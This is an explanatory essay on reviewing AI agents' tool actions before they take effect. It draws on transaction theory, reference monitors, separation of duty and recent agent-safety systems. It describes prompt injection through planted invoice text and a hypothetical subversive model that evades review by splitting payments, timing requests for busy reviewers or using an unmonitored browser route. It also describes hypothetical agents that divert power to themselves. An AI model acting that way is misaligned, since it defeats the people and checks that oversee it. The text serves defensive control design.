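# Reviewing AI agents' actions before they take effect, and what the admission layer must provide

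## Agent actions and the point at which they take effect

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on other computer systems through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a mail service or a payment service. Businesses use agents to change code, answer customers and keep accounts. This work produces effects, which are changes outside the model, such as new contents in a file, a message in someone's inbox or money leaving an account.

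Some plans for using models that might work against their operators depend on reviewing every effect in advance. These plans assume that software can pause an action partway while a person or another program examines it, and let it proceed only after a decision. How far this assumption holds depends on how agents act, and in particular on when an action can no longer be undone.

### The agent loop

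A language model only produces text, so it needs another program to act. In the process described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who connect the company's Claude models to other software, the developer's application gives the model a list of available tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which either makes another request or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same loop, in which the application also runs the code.

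This means that a program the operator controls can run each request immediately or wait for someone to approve it. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and it has usually executed the request by the time the operator's application receives any record of it. To review those actions beforehand, an operator would have to run equivalent tools on their own systems.

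### One invoice, three commit points

Suppose a small firm's agent handles supplier invoices. The agent corrects an amount in a shared spreadsheet, emails the supplier to confirm it, and pays $4,800. Inside the agent's loop, these three requests look alike because each is a tool name with some arguments. They differ in their commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw the effect.

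*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, and gives a usable rule for identifying when an action takes effect. An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to outsiders and the software can no longer roll it back automatically. A local change commits when the software moves it into the real workspace. An external effect commits when it is sent to a service, a person or a network address.

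If the agent edits a private copy of the spreadsheet, the edit is a staged effect, which the software can still apply or discard. It commits when a program copies the new version into the shared folder. If the tool writes directly to the shared file, execution and commit coincide, because a colleague may open the file a second later. The same can happen with databases. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that updates records in a small database and found that the update had committed before the tool returned its result. A rollback command issued afterwards had no open transaction to act on, so anyone watching the agent's output would have learned of the change too late to undo it that way.

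The email is easier to undo, at least in Gmail. The sender can set a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The commit point therefore comes up to 30 seconds after Gmail displays "Message sent". A mail tool without such a delay commits as soon as it sends the message.

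When the payment takes effect depends largely on the service. The firm can delete a draft payment, but once the service has accepted an order that it will not cancel, the firm can only ask for its money back. Mohammadi (2026) similarly argues in *The Irreversibility Budget* that a purchasing agent's cancelled draft order, completed order and signed long-term contract leave very different losses after the buyer has exhausted every remedy. Unless the service guarantees a cancellation period, it is prudent to assume that a payment takes effect when it is sent.

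### What remains possible afterwards

Database engineers had to deal with this problem long before there were agents. They group actions into transactions, which either happen completely or leave no trace, and so they need to know what to do with the actions already performed when a transaction fails halfway. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted actions by the answer:

- *Unprotected* actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
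- *Protected* actions are ones that the system can undo and must undo if the transaction fails. Ordinary database updates belong here, because the system keeps a log of the old and new values.
- *Real* actions admit no undoing once done. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, whose thread let him reverse his walk into the Labyrinth but did nothing for the Minotaur.

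Gray treats compensation separately, as a second action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. If a firm underpays an employee, it makes another payment. If a customer cancels a trip, the travel agent cancels the bookings with the airline and the hotel, which had regarded them as final until then. Gray also counts the commitment of a transaction as a real action, so an ordinary database update is protected only until its transaction commits. After that, the firm can alter it only by running another transaction.

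*Revisable by Design* (2026) applies these ideas to agents by sorting their actions into three classes. An action is reversible if an inverse action would return the world to its earlier state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can bring about an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. "Acceptable" leaves room for judgement. A refund may satisfy a firm that paid the wrong supplier, even if the firm waited weeks for it. The email in the example becomes irreversible once the supplier has read it, because a follow-up message can correct the information but cannot make the supplier forget it.

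Waghmare and Sufi treat even the spreadsheet edit as reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. In their experiments, when someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its original state, but the firm lost that person's work every time.

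Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the remaining 203, they labelled 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These are draft labels. One author reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, agreed with only 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. The proportions are therefore rough, but irreversible effects are clearly not rare among tools that change anything. Part of the reason, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, is that payments and sent messages are in systems the agent does not own. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any rollback mechanism.

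Gray recommended deferring real actions until the transaction commits. The system writes the intended action to a log and numbers it so that it does not perform the action twice if it restarts after a crash. A reviewer can use the same delay to check an agent's action before it takes effect.

### The admission layer

The admission layer imposes this delay on an agent. It receives each proposed effect and can *release*, *refuse* or *hold* it. A released effect proceeds to its commit point. A refused effect never happens, though the agent may propose something else. A held effect cannot reach its commit point until a reviewer, who may be a person, a program or another model, has decided whether to release it. Gray traces the transaction to contract law, where parties who distrust each other appoint an escrow officer to coordinate the closing of a deal. An admission layer has a similar role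 between an agent and the systems it acts on.

Many agent monitors allow only two outcomes. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends a tool call, computes the state that would result, and then either executes the call or blocks it with feedback to the agent. Two outcomes are enough when a program can decide immediately. But a person may need an hour, and the pending effect must be stored safely until they decide, so holding should be a separate verdict.

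Holding an action is useful only before its commit point. The admission layer has to hold the invoice payment before it is dispatched and the spreadsheet edit before it reaches the shared folder. It could in principle still stop the email during Gmail's 30-second cancellation period, but that gives a human reviewer very little time.

The admission layer must also identify the effects of each action it holds. One tool call can produce several effects, so the monitor in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) checks each intercepted effect separately, regardless of what the agent intended. Mohammadi likewise would not let the agent declare the type of effect it is proposing. A trusted registry determines the type from the tool's identity and the address it contacts, and treats anything it cannot identify as the most serious type that matches. An agent requesting a final transfer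 therefore cannot label it refundable.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a component like this dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers and commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), observed that the designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls were meant to contain accidents. The panel was worried about a legitimate user who writes programs to take control of the machine. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do.

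One of Anderson's three requirements is that the mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can make it approve anything. For an agent with a shell, this means keeping the admission layer's code, rules and queue of held effects where the agent cannot write to them.

The system must also invoke the mechanism on every access. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same protection and scrutiny as the mechanism itself. For agents, this requirement is complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the admission layer. It is difficult to achieve when an agent has several routes to the same file.

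Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly or that the system always invokes it. Hiring experts to break in cannot replace this analysis and testing because, as Anderson notes, the system's security is still unknown if they fail.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system's work, including work done on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

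Written instructions to the model work less well. Operators often put rules such as "never pay a new account without approval" in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The rule reaches the model through the same channel as the untrusted material it is supposed to govern, and that material can override it. The check therefore has to run outside the model, and it protects only the paths it covers.

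Unlike Anderson's monitor, an admission layer waits for a reviewer. Nobody can verify a human reviewer, or a large model acting as one, in the way Anderson had in mind. But the part that holds effects and ensures that none commits without a recorded decision can be small and verifiable. This is a good reason to build that part separately from whatever makes the decisions.

### Error, deception and subversion

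Anderson's contrast between accidents and malice also applies to agents, but agents add a third case between the two. Suppose the invoice agent asks to send money to the wrong bank account.

The model may have made a mistake, copying a digit incorrectly while trying to do the job. Or someone may have misled it. The invoice might contain a sentence telling the reader to use a new account, and the model followed it because it receives both the operator's instructions and the supplier's document as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The third possibility is a subversive model, meaning a model that may deliberately work against the people who run it. Such a model can choose the wrong account and attach a plausible explanation to the request without an outsider planting anything. Because the definition says "may", an operator can plan for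 a subversive model without proof of having one.

The request might be identical in all three cases, so a reviewer often cannot tell them apart by looking at it, but they put quite different demands on the layer. A copying error is accidental, so it is no more likely to produce a payment that a check lets through. Someone who plants text does so deliberately, but usually has a limited view of the firm's controls, and the operator can at least treat outside documents with suspicion. A subversive model writes every request and sees which ones the layer refuses. It can split a large payment into several small ones or save a doubtful request for a busy afternoon, and cleaning up its inputs would not stop it.

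According to Li and colleagues, today's agent software mostly treats the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed on the assumption that any running program may be hostile. Some recent agent designs also allow for a hostile model. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) has to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* goes further and proves that the effects that get through obey the rules whatever actions the model proposes, provided that the monitor intercepts the effects and interprets them correctly.

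Such a guarantee is only as good as the rules and the information they rely on. *Agenra* describes a monitor that correctly follows its lookup rule while a compromised directory supplies the wrong address. Similarly, if a firm pays only the accounts listed in its supplier directory, someone who alters the directory can get a payment to the wrong account past a monitor that applies the rule perfectly.

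## The case for reviewing actions before they take effect

An operator cannot find out whether a model is subversive by asking it. The invoice agent can explain why it chose a particular account, but an honest model and a subversive one might give the same explanation. A clean record is weak evidence too, since a model waiting for a large enough payment would behave well until then. Looking inside the model cannot yet settle the question either. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), points out that nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or numbers inside the model, the way engineers could trace older software's behaviour to particular lines of code.

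Prior review lets an operator judge an action without knowing the motive behind it. Suppose an agent asks to pay $4,800 to an account. A reviewer can look up the supplier's account number, find the invoice and ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. These checks rely on people and records outside the model. If the payment is correct, the firm loses nothing by releasing it, even if the model has bad intentions. If the account is wrong, the reviewer should refuse the payment and can work out later whether the cause was a copying error, a planted instruction or subversion.

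Some actions are much harder to judge this way. A reviewer can check a payment's amount, recipient and reason, but a change to a large program may contain a flaw that does no damage for months, and finding it can take as much skill as writing the code. Some actions are harmful only in combination. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, describes a case in which no single step justifies stopping the agent and the harm appears only in the total. Similarly, a reviewer who sees one payment at a time can miss a large theft split into small invoices, so the reviewer also needs the running total.

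### Why the timing matters

Suppose an employee checks the $4,800 payment against the supplier directory and finds that the account is wrong. If the payment is still on hold, the employee refuses it, and the firm pays the right account an hour late. If the employee checks at the end of the month instead, the work and the evidence are the same, but the firm has already lost $4,800 and has to ask a stranger to return it.

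A stop button does not give the same protection, because somebody has to notice the problem and press it in time. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop*, an agent liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can react. In another, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity takes several days to return, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. These scenarios are hypothetical and are not evidence of how often stops fail, but in both the damage is done by the time anyone can intervene. An admission layer would have held the sale and the diversion of power for review, though the reviewer would still have had to realise that the diversion would shut down the plants.

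Prior review also gives the operator evidence of an attempt before any harm has occurred. A firm that refuses a plainly fraudulent payment can revoke the agent's access immediately, whereas a firm that relies on audits has no evidence until after its first loss. Audits work reasonably well on employees partly because those who expect to be caught stealing fear losing their jobs and possibly their liberty. It is unclear whether anything comparable would restrain a subversive model.

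Review also delays harmless actions. If one payment in 10,000 is harmful, reviewing every payment delays 9,999 harmless ones. The case for review is therefore strongest where a single mistake does serious harm and is hard to reverse, and weak for actions such as writing a draft that the agent can freely rewrite.

### Separation of duty

Businesses applied this reasoning to their own employees before AI agents existed. In many accounts departments, a clerk enters a payment and a different person approves it, a practice called separation of duty. The firm does not have to decide whether the clerk is honest, because a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice. The second person may also catch careless mistakes.

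In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built this practice into a model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military work on the subject had concentrated on keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson were interested in integrity, which means protecting data from corruption, whether by accident or by malice. Their model has four main parts:

- *Constrained data items* are the records that the firm wants to protect, such as its ledger and its list of pending payments.
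- *Transformation procedures* are the only programs that may change those records. Each one must take the records from one valid state to another.
- *Integrity verification procedures* check that the records are valid at a given moment, for example that the ledger balances.
- *Allowed relations* are a list of who may run which procedure on which records. Each entry names a user, a procedure and a set of data items.

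In the payment example, the list lets the clerk run "enter payment" on the pending payments and lets the manager run "approve payment" on the same records. No entry lets the clerk run "approve payment". The clerk also cannot open the payment file in a text editor and mark a payment as approved, because the editor is not one of the permitted procedures. Every procedure must log enough for someone to reconstruct what happened. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of people entitled to run it, and that person may not run it. Otherwise, they could add themselves to the list of approvers.

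An agent can take the clerk's place. It can propose a payment, but only the reviewer can release it. Until then, the payment is just an entry in the firm's own records and has not reached its commit point. Because only a reviewer may release a payment, the agent must have no way to edit the list of reviewers.

Clark and Wilson's rule for outside information is harder to apply. A supplier's invoice is an *unconstrained data item*, meaning nobody has yet checked it. Any procedure that accepts one must either convert it into a valid record or reject it, whatever it contains. Programmers can meet this requirement for a short program that reads an account number, but not for a language model, because nobody can test its response to every possible invoice. The sensible solution is to treat the agent's output as unchecked too, and to put the certified procedure after the agent, where it receives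 the proposed payment.

Separation of duty also depends on the two people being independent. A clerk who wants help with a fraud has to approach the manager and risk exposure. If the agent and the reviewer are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, or conceivably a motive, and then two entries in the log represent only one judgement. A manager who approves everything the clerk enters creates much the same problem.

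### Models as insiders

Nadella's October 2026 essay extends this thinking from employees to models. He proposes that companies treat models as insider risks, the term security departments use for people with legitimate access to important systems. He does not assume that models are malicious, but any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies have decades of experience limiting the damage by giving each insider an identity, restricting privileges and keeping logs. He writes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company that buys its model from an outside provider remains responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the provider has given.

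Nadella repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, illustrates it with a brilliant analyst whom no bank would let sign for its treasury account. The analyst's ability and authority are separate questions, and different people answer them. Neely thinks most companies that deploy AI answer both with a single click.

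Several of Nadella's recommendations support prior review. Nadella argues that the controls on what a model can do must sit outside the model, citing the 1970s principle behind the reference monitor, and that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning in a form people can read, but does not consider this enough, because developers cannot yet ensure that the displayed reasoning is faithful. Using one model to check another is worthwhile, but it can result in one opaque system monitoring a second inside a third.

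However, Nadella's essay does not recommend that someone approve each important action in advance. It calls for tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, which is most useful afterwards, and for independent control over what a model can access, which limits the agent beforehand. Its "emergency brake" would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task, but in the portfolio case that person would probably act only after the sale. The essay gives good support to the premise that companies should not rely on a model's motives, but it leaves open which control they should mainly use.

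Microsoft has also tried to influence how the model itself behaves. In September 2026, its AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models Microsoft builds. The code ranks human control above finishing a task. The models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), which links these rules to the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. The code also takes precedence over users' preferences and the demands of any particular task, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, and it forbids models to use deception or collusion to escape human control. Microsoft attributed the timing partly to recent large-scale hacking campaigns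 involving AI agents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

This ranking matters when a reviewer has refused an agent's action. An agent that values completing the task above all else has a reason to look for another way to pay the supplier. An agent that follows Microsoft's draft would report that it could not make the payment, which under the code is a better result than going around the reviewer to make it. But a company cannot verify that a model has adopted the code, any more than it can verify the model's other motives. This training may reduce the number of harmful actions the model attempts, and an admission layer reviews the ones it still attempts before they take effect.

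### Three conditions for stopping a harmful action

The argument so far depends on a competent reviewer seeing a harmful action before it takes effect. This assumption has three parts, and each can fail separately.

First, the action must reach the admission layer. If the invoice agent can log in to the bank's website through a browser that the layer does not cover, the reviewer never sees the payment.

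The action must then stay held until the reviewer decides. Displaying "awaiting approval" on a screen is not enough if the payment can go out in the meantime. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that stop and approval functions in widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, did not reliably hold actions back.

Finally, the reviewer must decide correctly. The firm will still lose its money if the layer holds a payment for review but the reviewer approves it despite a wrong account number.

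Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose that 95% of harmful actions reach the layer, that 98% of those stay held until the decision, and that the reviewer refuses 90% of the ones that do. The layer then stops

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.838,

or about 84% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 50 never reach the layer, 19 reach it but take effect before the decision, and the reviewer mistakenly releases 93. In total, 162 get through, although none of the three rates looks alarming by itself.

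The multiplication is valid only if each percentage refers to the actions that survived the previous step. An operator who tests the three parts separately measures something slightly different. For instance, the reviewer might refuse 90% of all the harmful requests in a test, including some that would never have reached the layer in practice. In that case, the combined figure depends on how much the failures overlap. If no two failures fall on the same action, the failure rates of 5%, 2% and 10% add up and the layer stops 83% of harmful actions. It stops about 84% if the failures are independent, and 90% if they overlap as much as possible.

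The same calculation can be used to estimate the gain from improving one part alone. With a perfect reviewer, the layer would still stop only 93%, because some actions would bypass the layer or escape from it. If every action reached the layer and the other two rates stayed the same, the total would rise to 88%. The reviewer is the largest source of failures in this example, but a firm with a careful reviewer and an unguarded browser would have different priorities.

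An agent may also try more than once. If each attempt independently has an 84% chance of failing, the chance that five attempts all fail is only about 41%. If the operator shuts the agent down after the first refusal, a harmful action can succeed only on the first attempt, which has a probability of about 16%. But the operator would then have to either shut down agents that had only miscopied a digit or have some way to recognise suspicious refusals.

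### When the model can choose its moment

Each of these percentages is an average over a set of harmful actions. An average is a reasonable guide to copying errors, but not to a subversive model, which can wait to make its requests until reviewers are busy.

Take the reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful payments. Suppose that this figure comes from a test in which four-fifths of the payments arrived in quiet hours, when the reviewer caught 98%, and the rest arrived in busy hours, when the reviewer caught 58%. The average is

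0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90.

A subversive model can save its harmful payments for busy hours, when reviewers catch only 58% of the harmful payments they see. If the other two rates stay the same, the layer stops 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.58, or about 54%, of the model's attempts. That is down from 84%, even though the software, staff and test results haven't changed.

The first condition can fail even more completely. If 5% of harmful actions bypass the layer through an uncovered browser, a model that has identified this route can send every harmful payment through it, and the layer will stop none of them.

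More generally, a test measures the layer's average success across various conditions, weighted by the tester's choice of cases. A model that can choose when and how to act can change those weights. In the worst case, it acts only under the condition where the layer performs most poorly, so the relevant figure is the layer's lowest success rate among the conditions that the model can recognise and wait for.

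A real model may not know enough to do this. It has to work out when the reviewers are busy, perhaps from how quickly they return decisions or from a staff calendar it can read. Probing the layer with harmful requests is risky for the model because each refusal leaves a record. Some opportunities also expire before a good moment arrives. In the example, the layer would probably provide between 54% and 84% protection against a model that had partial knowledge of the reviewers' schedule and knew of no way around the layer.

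Operators can make it harder for an agent to choose a time when review is weak by keeping staff schedules from it and assigning reviewers unpredictably. They can also let held payments wait overnight when the queue is long, which removes much of the advantage of acting on a busy afternoon. Finally, they can focus on improving review where it is weakest. Raising the reviewer's success rate in quiet hours from 98% to 100% would improve the test average slightly but do nothing against a model that waits for busy hours. Raising the busy-hour rate from 58% to 90% would bring protection against that model back up to 84%.

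Studying past incidents is a poor way to find these weak points, because a subversive model that acts only when it expects to succeed will leave few failed attempts, and the firm may not discover the successful ones. Testers have to look deliberately, by submitting harmless imitations of fraudulent payments at the busiest times and through every route they can find. Anderson's warning about hired experts still applies to this testing.

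## The case for letting agents act and undoing the harm

Review delays harmless actions too, so an operator might prefer to let the agent act, watch for trouble and undo whatever goes wrong. Suppose reviewing an action takes one minute, undoing a bad one takes 30, and one action in 1,000 is bad. Over 1,000 actions, the operator would spend 1,000 minutes on review but only 30 on repairs. In this example, review would save time only if more than one action in 30 were bad.

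The comparison assumes that bad actions are rare, that someone notices each one, and that repair removes all the harm. The first assumption is plausible, because few firms would keep an agent that was often wrong, although the error rate must vary a lot with the agent and the job.

Chen and colleagues measured how much review slows agents down by timing 45 tasks with and without Cordon, their transaction system. When risky actions had to wait for approval and always received it, the mean task time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, or by 22.7%. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, so the wait must have added roughly 12 seconds per task, about twice the net increase. These approvals followed a fixed policy, and a person who had to read each request would probably take longer. When the policy was instead to reject risky actions, tasks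 finished 7.5% sooner on average because many of them stopped early.

Agents also discard a lot of their own work. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, a company that hosts databases, agents created 20 times more branches (separate working copies of a database) and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight. It might try many rosters, each requiring dozens of database updates, and keep only one. A reviewer who examined every update would spend most of their time on changes that the agent was about to discard. The Neon figures come without details of the comparison, and frequent rollback is a sign of experimentation rather than harm. Still, they suggest that agents benefit from being able to undo changes easily.

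### Transactions and sagas

For decades, databases have let work proceed and rolled it back if it failed. Suppose the firm's accounting program records the $4,800 payment as one transaction, which lowers the firm's bank balance and then the amount the firm owes the supplier. If the computer crashes between these two changes, the books no longer balance. When the database restarts, it uses its log to undo the uncommitted transaction and restore the old bank balance. Nobody has to approve the first change, because it cannot become permanent without the second.

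Engineers summarise what a transaction guarantees with the acronym ACID:

- *Atomicity*: either all of the changes take effect or none do.
- *Consistency*: the committed result obeys the database's rules, for example that the ledger balances.
- *Isolation*: transactions that run at the same time do not interfere with each other.
- *Durability*: committed changes survive a crash.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts these properties to agents. An agent may do the same job differently each time, so the paper places conditions on the result the agent commits, not on the steps it takes. The paper's version of atomicity is also weaker than the original. If a task fails, the system rolls back or compensates for the recoverable effects, which leaves open what happens to the others.

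Some databases take the idea of acting first further with optimistic concurrency control, which lets transactions run side by side without locking the records they use. Before a transaction commits, the database checks whether another transaction has changed any data the first one read. If so, the database discards the first transaction's work and the program tries again. This is efficient when conflicts are rare, much as undoing harm is efficient when bad actions are rare.

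However, a database can roll back only its own records, and it has to stop others from relying on them until the transaction commits. This is practical for a few milliseconds, but not for a trip that takes an hour to book with three companies, none of which will let a customer's software freeze its records.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed long jobs of this kind in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits immediately, and the programmer supplies a compensation for it, C₁, C₂ and so on. If every step succeeds, the job is done. If a step fails after the first k have succeeded, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so that the whole sequence is

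T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose an agent books a flight for $600 and a hotel for $400, then finds that the rental company has no cars left. The car booking failed, so it needs no compensation. The saga cancels the hotel, which charges a $50 fee, and then the flight, which is fully refunded. It cancels in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

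The traveller has no trip and has lost $50. In the meantime, the airline treated the seat as sold and may have turned another customer away. A saga therefore gives up isolation and provides only approximate atomicity, but it can work across companies that share no database.

### Private branches of the file system

The simplest way to make an agent's work reversible is to give it a private copy to work on. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this for files. It is meant for an agent that tries several solutions at once, such as three repairs for the same software bug, and keeps the first that works.

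The prototype, BranchFS, creates a branch for each attempt and makes the original folder read-only. A new branch is almost empty, so when the agent opens a file it has not changed, BranchFS supplies the original. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies it into the branch's private layer and makes the change there. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker that hides the original. The agent therefore works in what looks like a complete folder, and each attempt's changes stay separate from the others'.

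If an attempt succeeds, for example by passing the software's tests, it commits. BranchFS applies the attempt's deletions to the original folder and then copies in the changed files. It also invalidates the competing branches, since they started from a version that is now out of date. If an attempt fails, BranchFS discards the attempt's private layer and leaves the original folder unchanged.

Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder contained 100 files or 10,000. Committing a kilobyte of changes also took about 0.3 milliseconds, and committing a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. A single response from a language model typically takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so branching and committing would add little delay.

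A branch's changes are staged effects until it commits, so an operator could have a reviewer inspect them first. But in the basic design, the first successful attempt commits without a reviewer. Tests are good at showing whether a repair works but poor at detecting a back door, so working code with a hidden flaw from a subversive model would pass as easily as an honest model's code.

BranchFS also covers only files. Wang and Zheng have designed a companion operating-system function that would confine the programs an agent starts and shut them down when a branch ends, but they have not built it yet. Neither BranchFS nor this function can recall an email that the agent sent before an attempt failed. Wang and Zheng suggest storing network traffic and other external actions until the branch commits, and discarding them if it aborts.

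### Checking a whole task before it commits

Cordon already does this for external effects. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an agent diagnosing a service outage. The agent reads logs that contain an API key, which programs use like a password. It summarises the logs, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but if the summary contains the key, the message will leak it.

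Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them but nobody else can. It puts the Slack message in an outbox. As the agent works, Cordon also records which results came from which, so that it can trace the message back through the summary to the logs. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon applies this rule:

commit(T) requires valid(T, C) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D).

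T is the task's transaction. It is valid if it satisfies the constraints C, which are the user's current intent, the authority the agent has received and the operator's policy. E is the set of external effects, all of which must still be in the outbox. W is the set of files the agent has written and D is the set it has deleted. Cordon must still be able to restore both. In the example, the transaction is invalid because a secret would reach a recipient without authority to see it, so Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the message. If the policy requires human approval instead, Cordon holds the message until a person decides.

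To test this, Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows. In one, a routine-looking helper command changed the remote login settings. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted many files. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the effect had committed. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect committed.

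The same researchers designed the system, the workflows and the simplified rivals, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment shows that checking the whole task can catch harm that is invisible in any single call, but not how Cordon would fare against a model that was trying to hide the connection between a secret and a message. The extra checking did not appear to make the agent worse at ordinary work. The agent solved 90% of the customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark with Cordon and 87.5% without it.

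Cordon was also good at undoing local damage. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, it rolled back the bad step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences between the restored files and the originals, and no task could resume. After a more thorough Git cleanup, 12 of the 15 could resume. Git does not track files until they are added to it, and it does not restore every file permission.

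These rollback results concern files, though. Cordon protects against a bad Slack message by not sending it. Once it has released a message, it can only record what happened and help the operator compensate.

### A gate for irreversible effects

Atomix, a system that Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe, is closer to a pure strategy of acting first, because it lets some external effects happen immediately. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that tells Atomix what kind of effect a call will have:

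- *Reversible* effects, such as refundable bookings, happen at once, and Atomix keeps a compensation ready.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as writing to a local file, wait until the transaction commits.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait behind a gate. The agent receives a notice that its request is in a queue and carries on working.

Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example also wants to email an itinerary to a client. It books the flight and the hotel and receives real confirmations from both companies. It then asks to send the email, which Atomix puts behind the gate, and tries to rent the car.

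If the rental succeeds, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction so that the agent cannot add to it. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, such as another agent's change to the hotel reservation. It also checks that nothing the agent relied on has since changed. It then accepts the bookings as final and sends the email. If the rental fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the flight, as a saga would, and deletes the unsent email.

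Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a workflow that sent real messages to a test destination. They made the task fail in five ways, including a broken tool, a timeout and a veto just before commit, and ran 100 trials of each. Any message sent during these 500 trials was invalid because it belonged to an abandoned task.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
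| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying the task | 200 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks and a log, with a gate written for each tool | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

In a further 500 trials, the task succeeded and the message was supposed to go out. Atomix and every other method sent all 500, so Atomix's gate did not block legitimate messages. Two older methods also matched Atomix's perfect score on invalid messages. The advantage Mohammadi and colleagues claim over them is convenience, since an Atomix adapter needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 to 50 for the older methods.

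No model in this experiment was trying to send anything harmful. The result shows that the gate stays shut when a task aborts, but not whether anyone will abort the right tasks. In a smaller test, Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions that completed normally but broke a rule about their content, and Atomix committed all 22. After they added a check just before commit, it committed none. An operator who wanted the email reviewed would have to put the reviewer at the same point.

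Atomix also helps agents recover from ordinary faults. In retail tasks from τ-bench where each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong, agents using Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind. Agents using six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. Restoring a saved state and replaying the task did about as well, at 53%, but this method does nothing about messages already sent, and agents using it sent 200 invalid messages in the other experiment.

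### When there is nothing to roll back

Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone, however good the engineering. If an agent leaks an API key, the firm can cancel it and issue another, but the firm has no way to take back the names in a leaked customer list once someone has read them.

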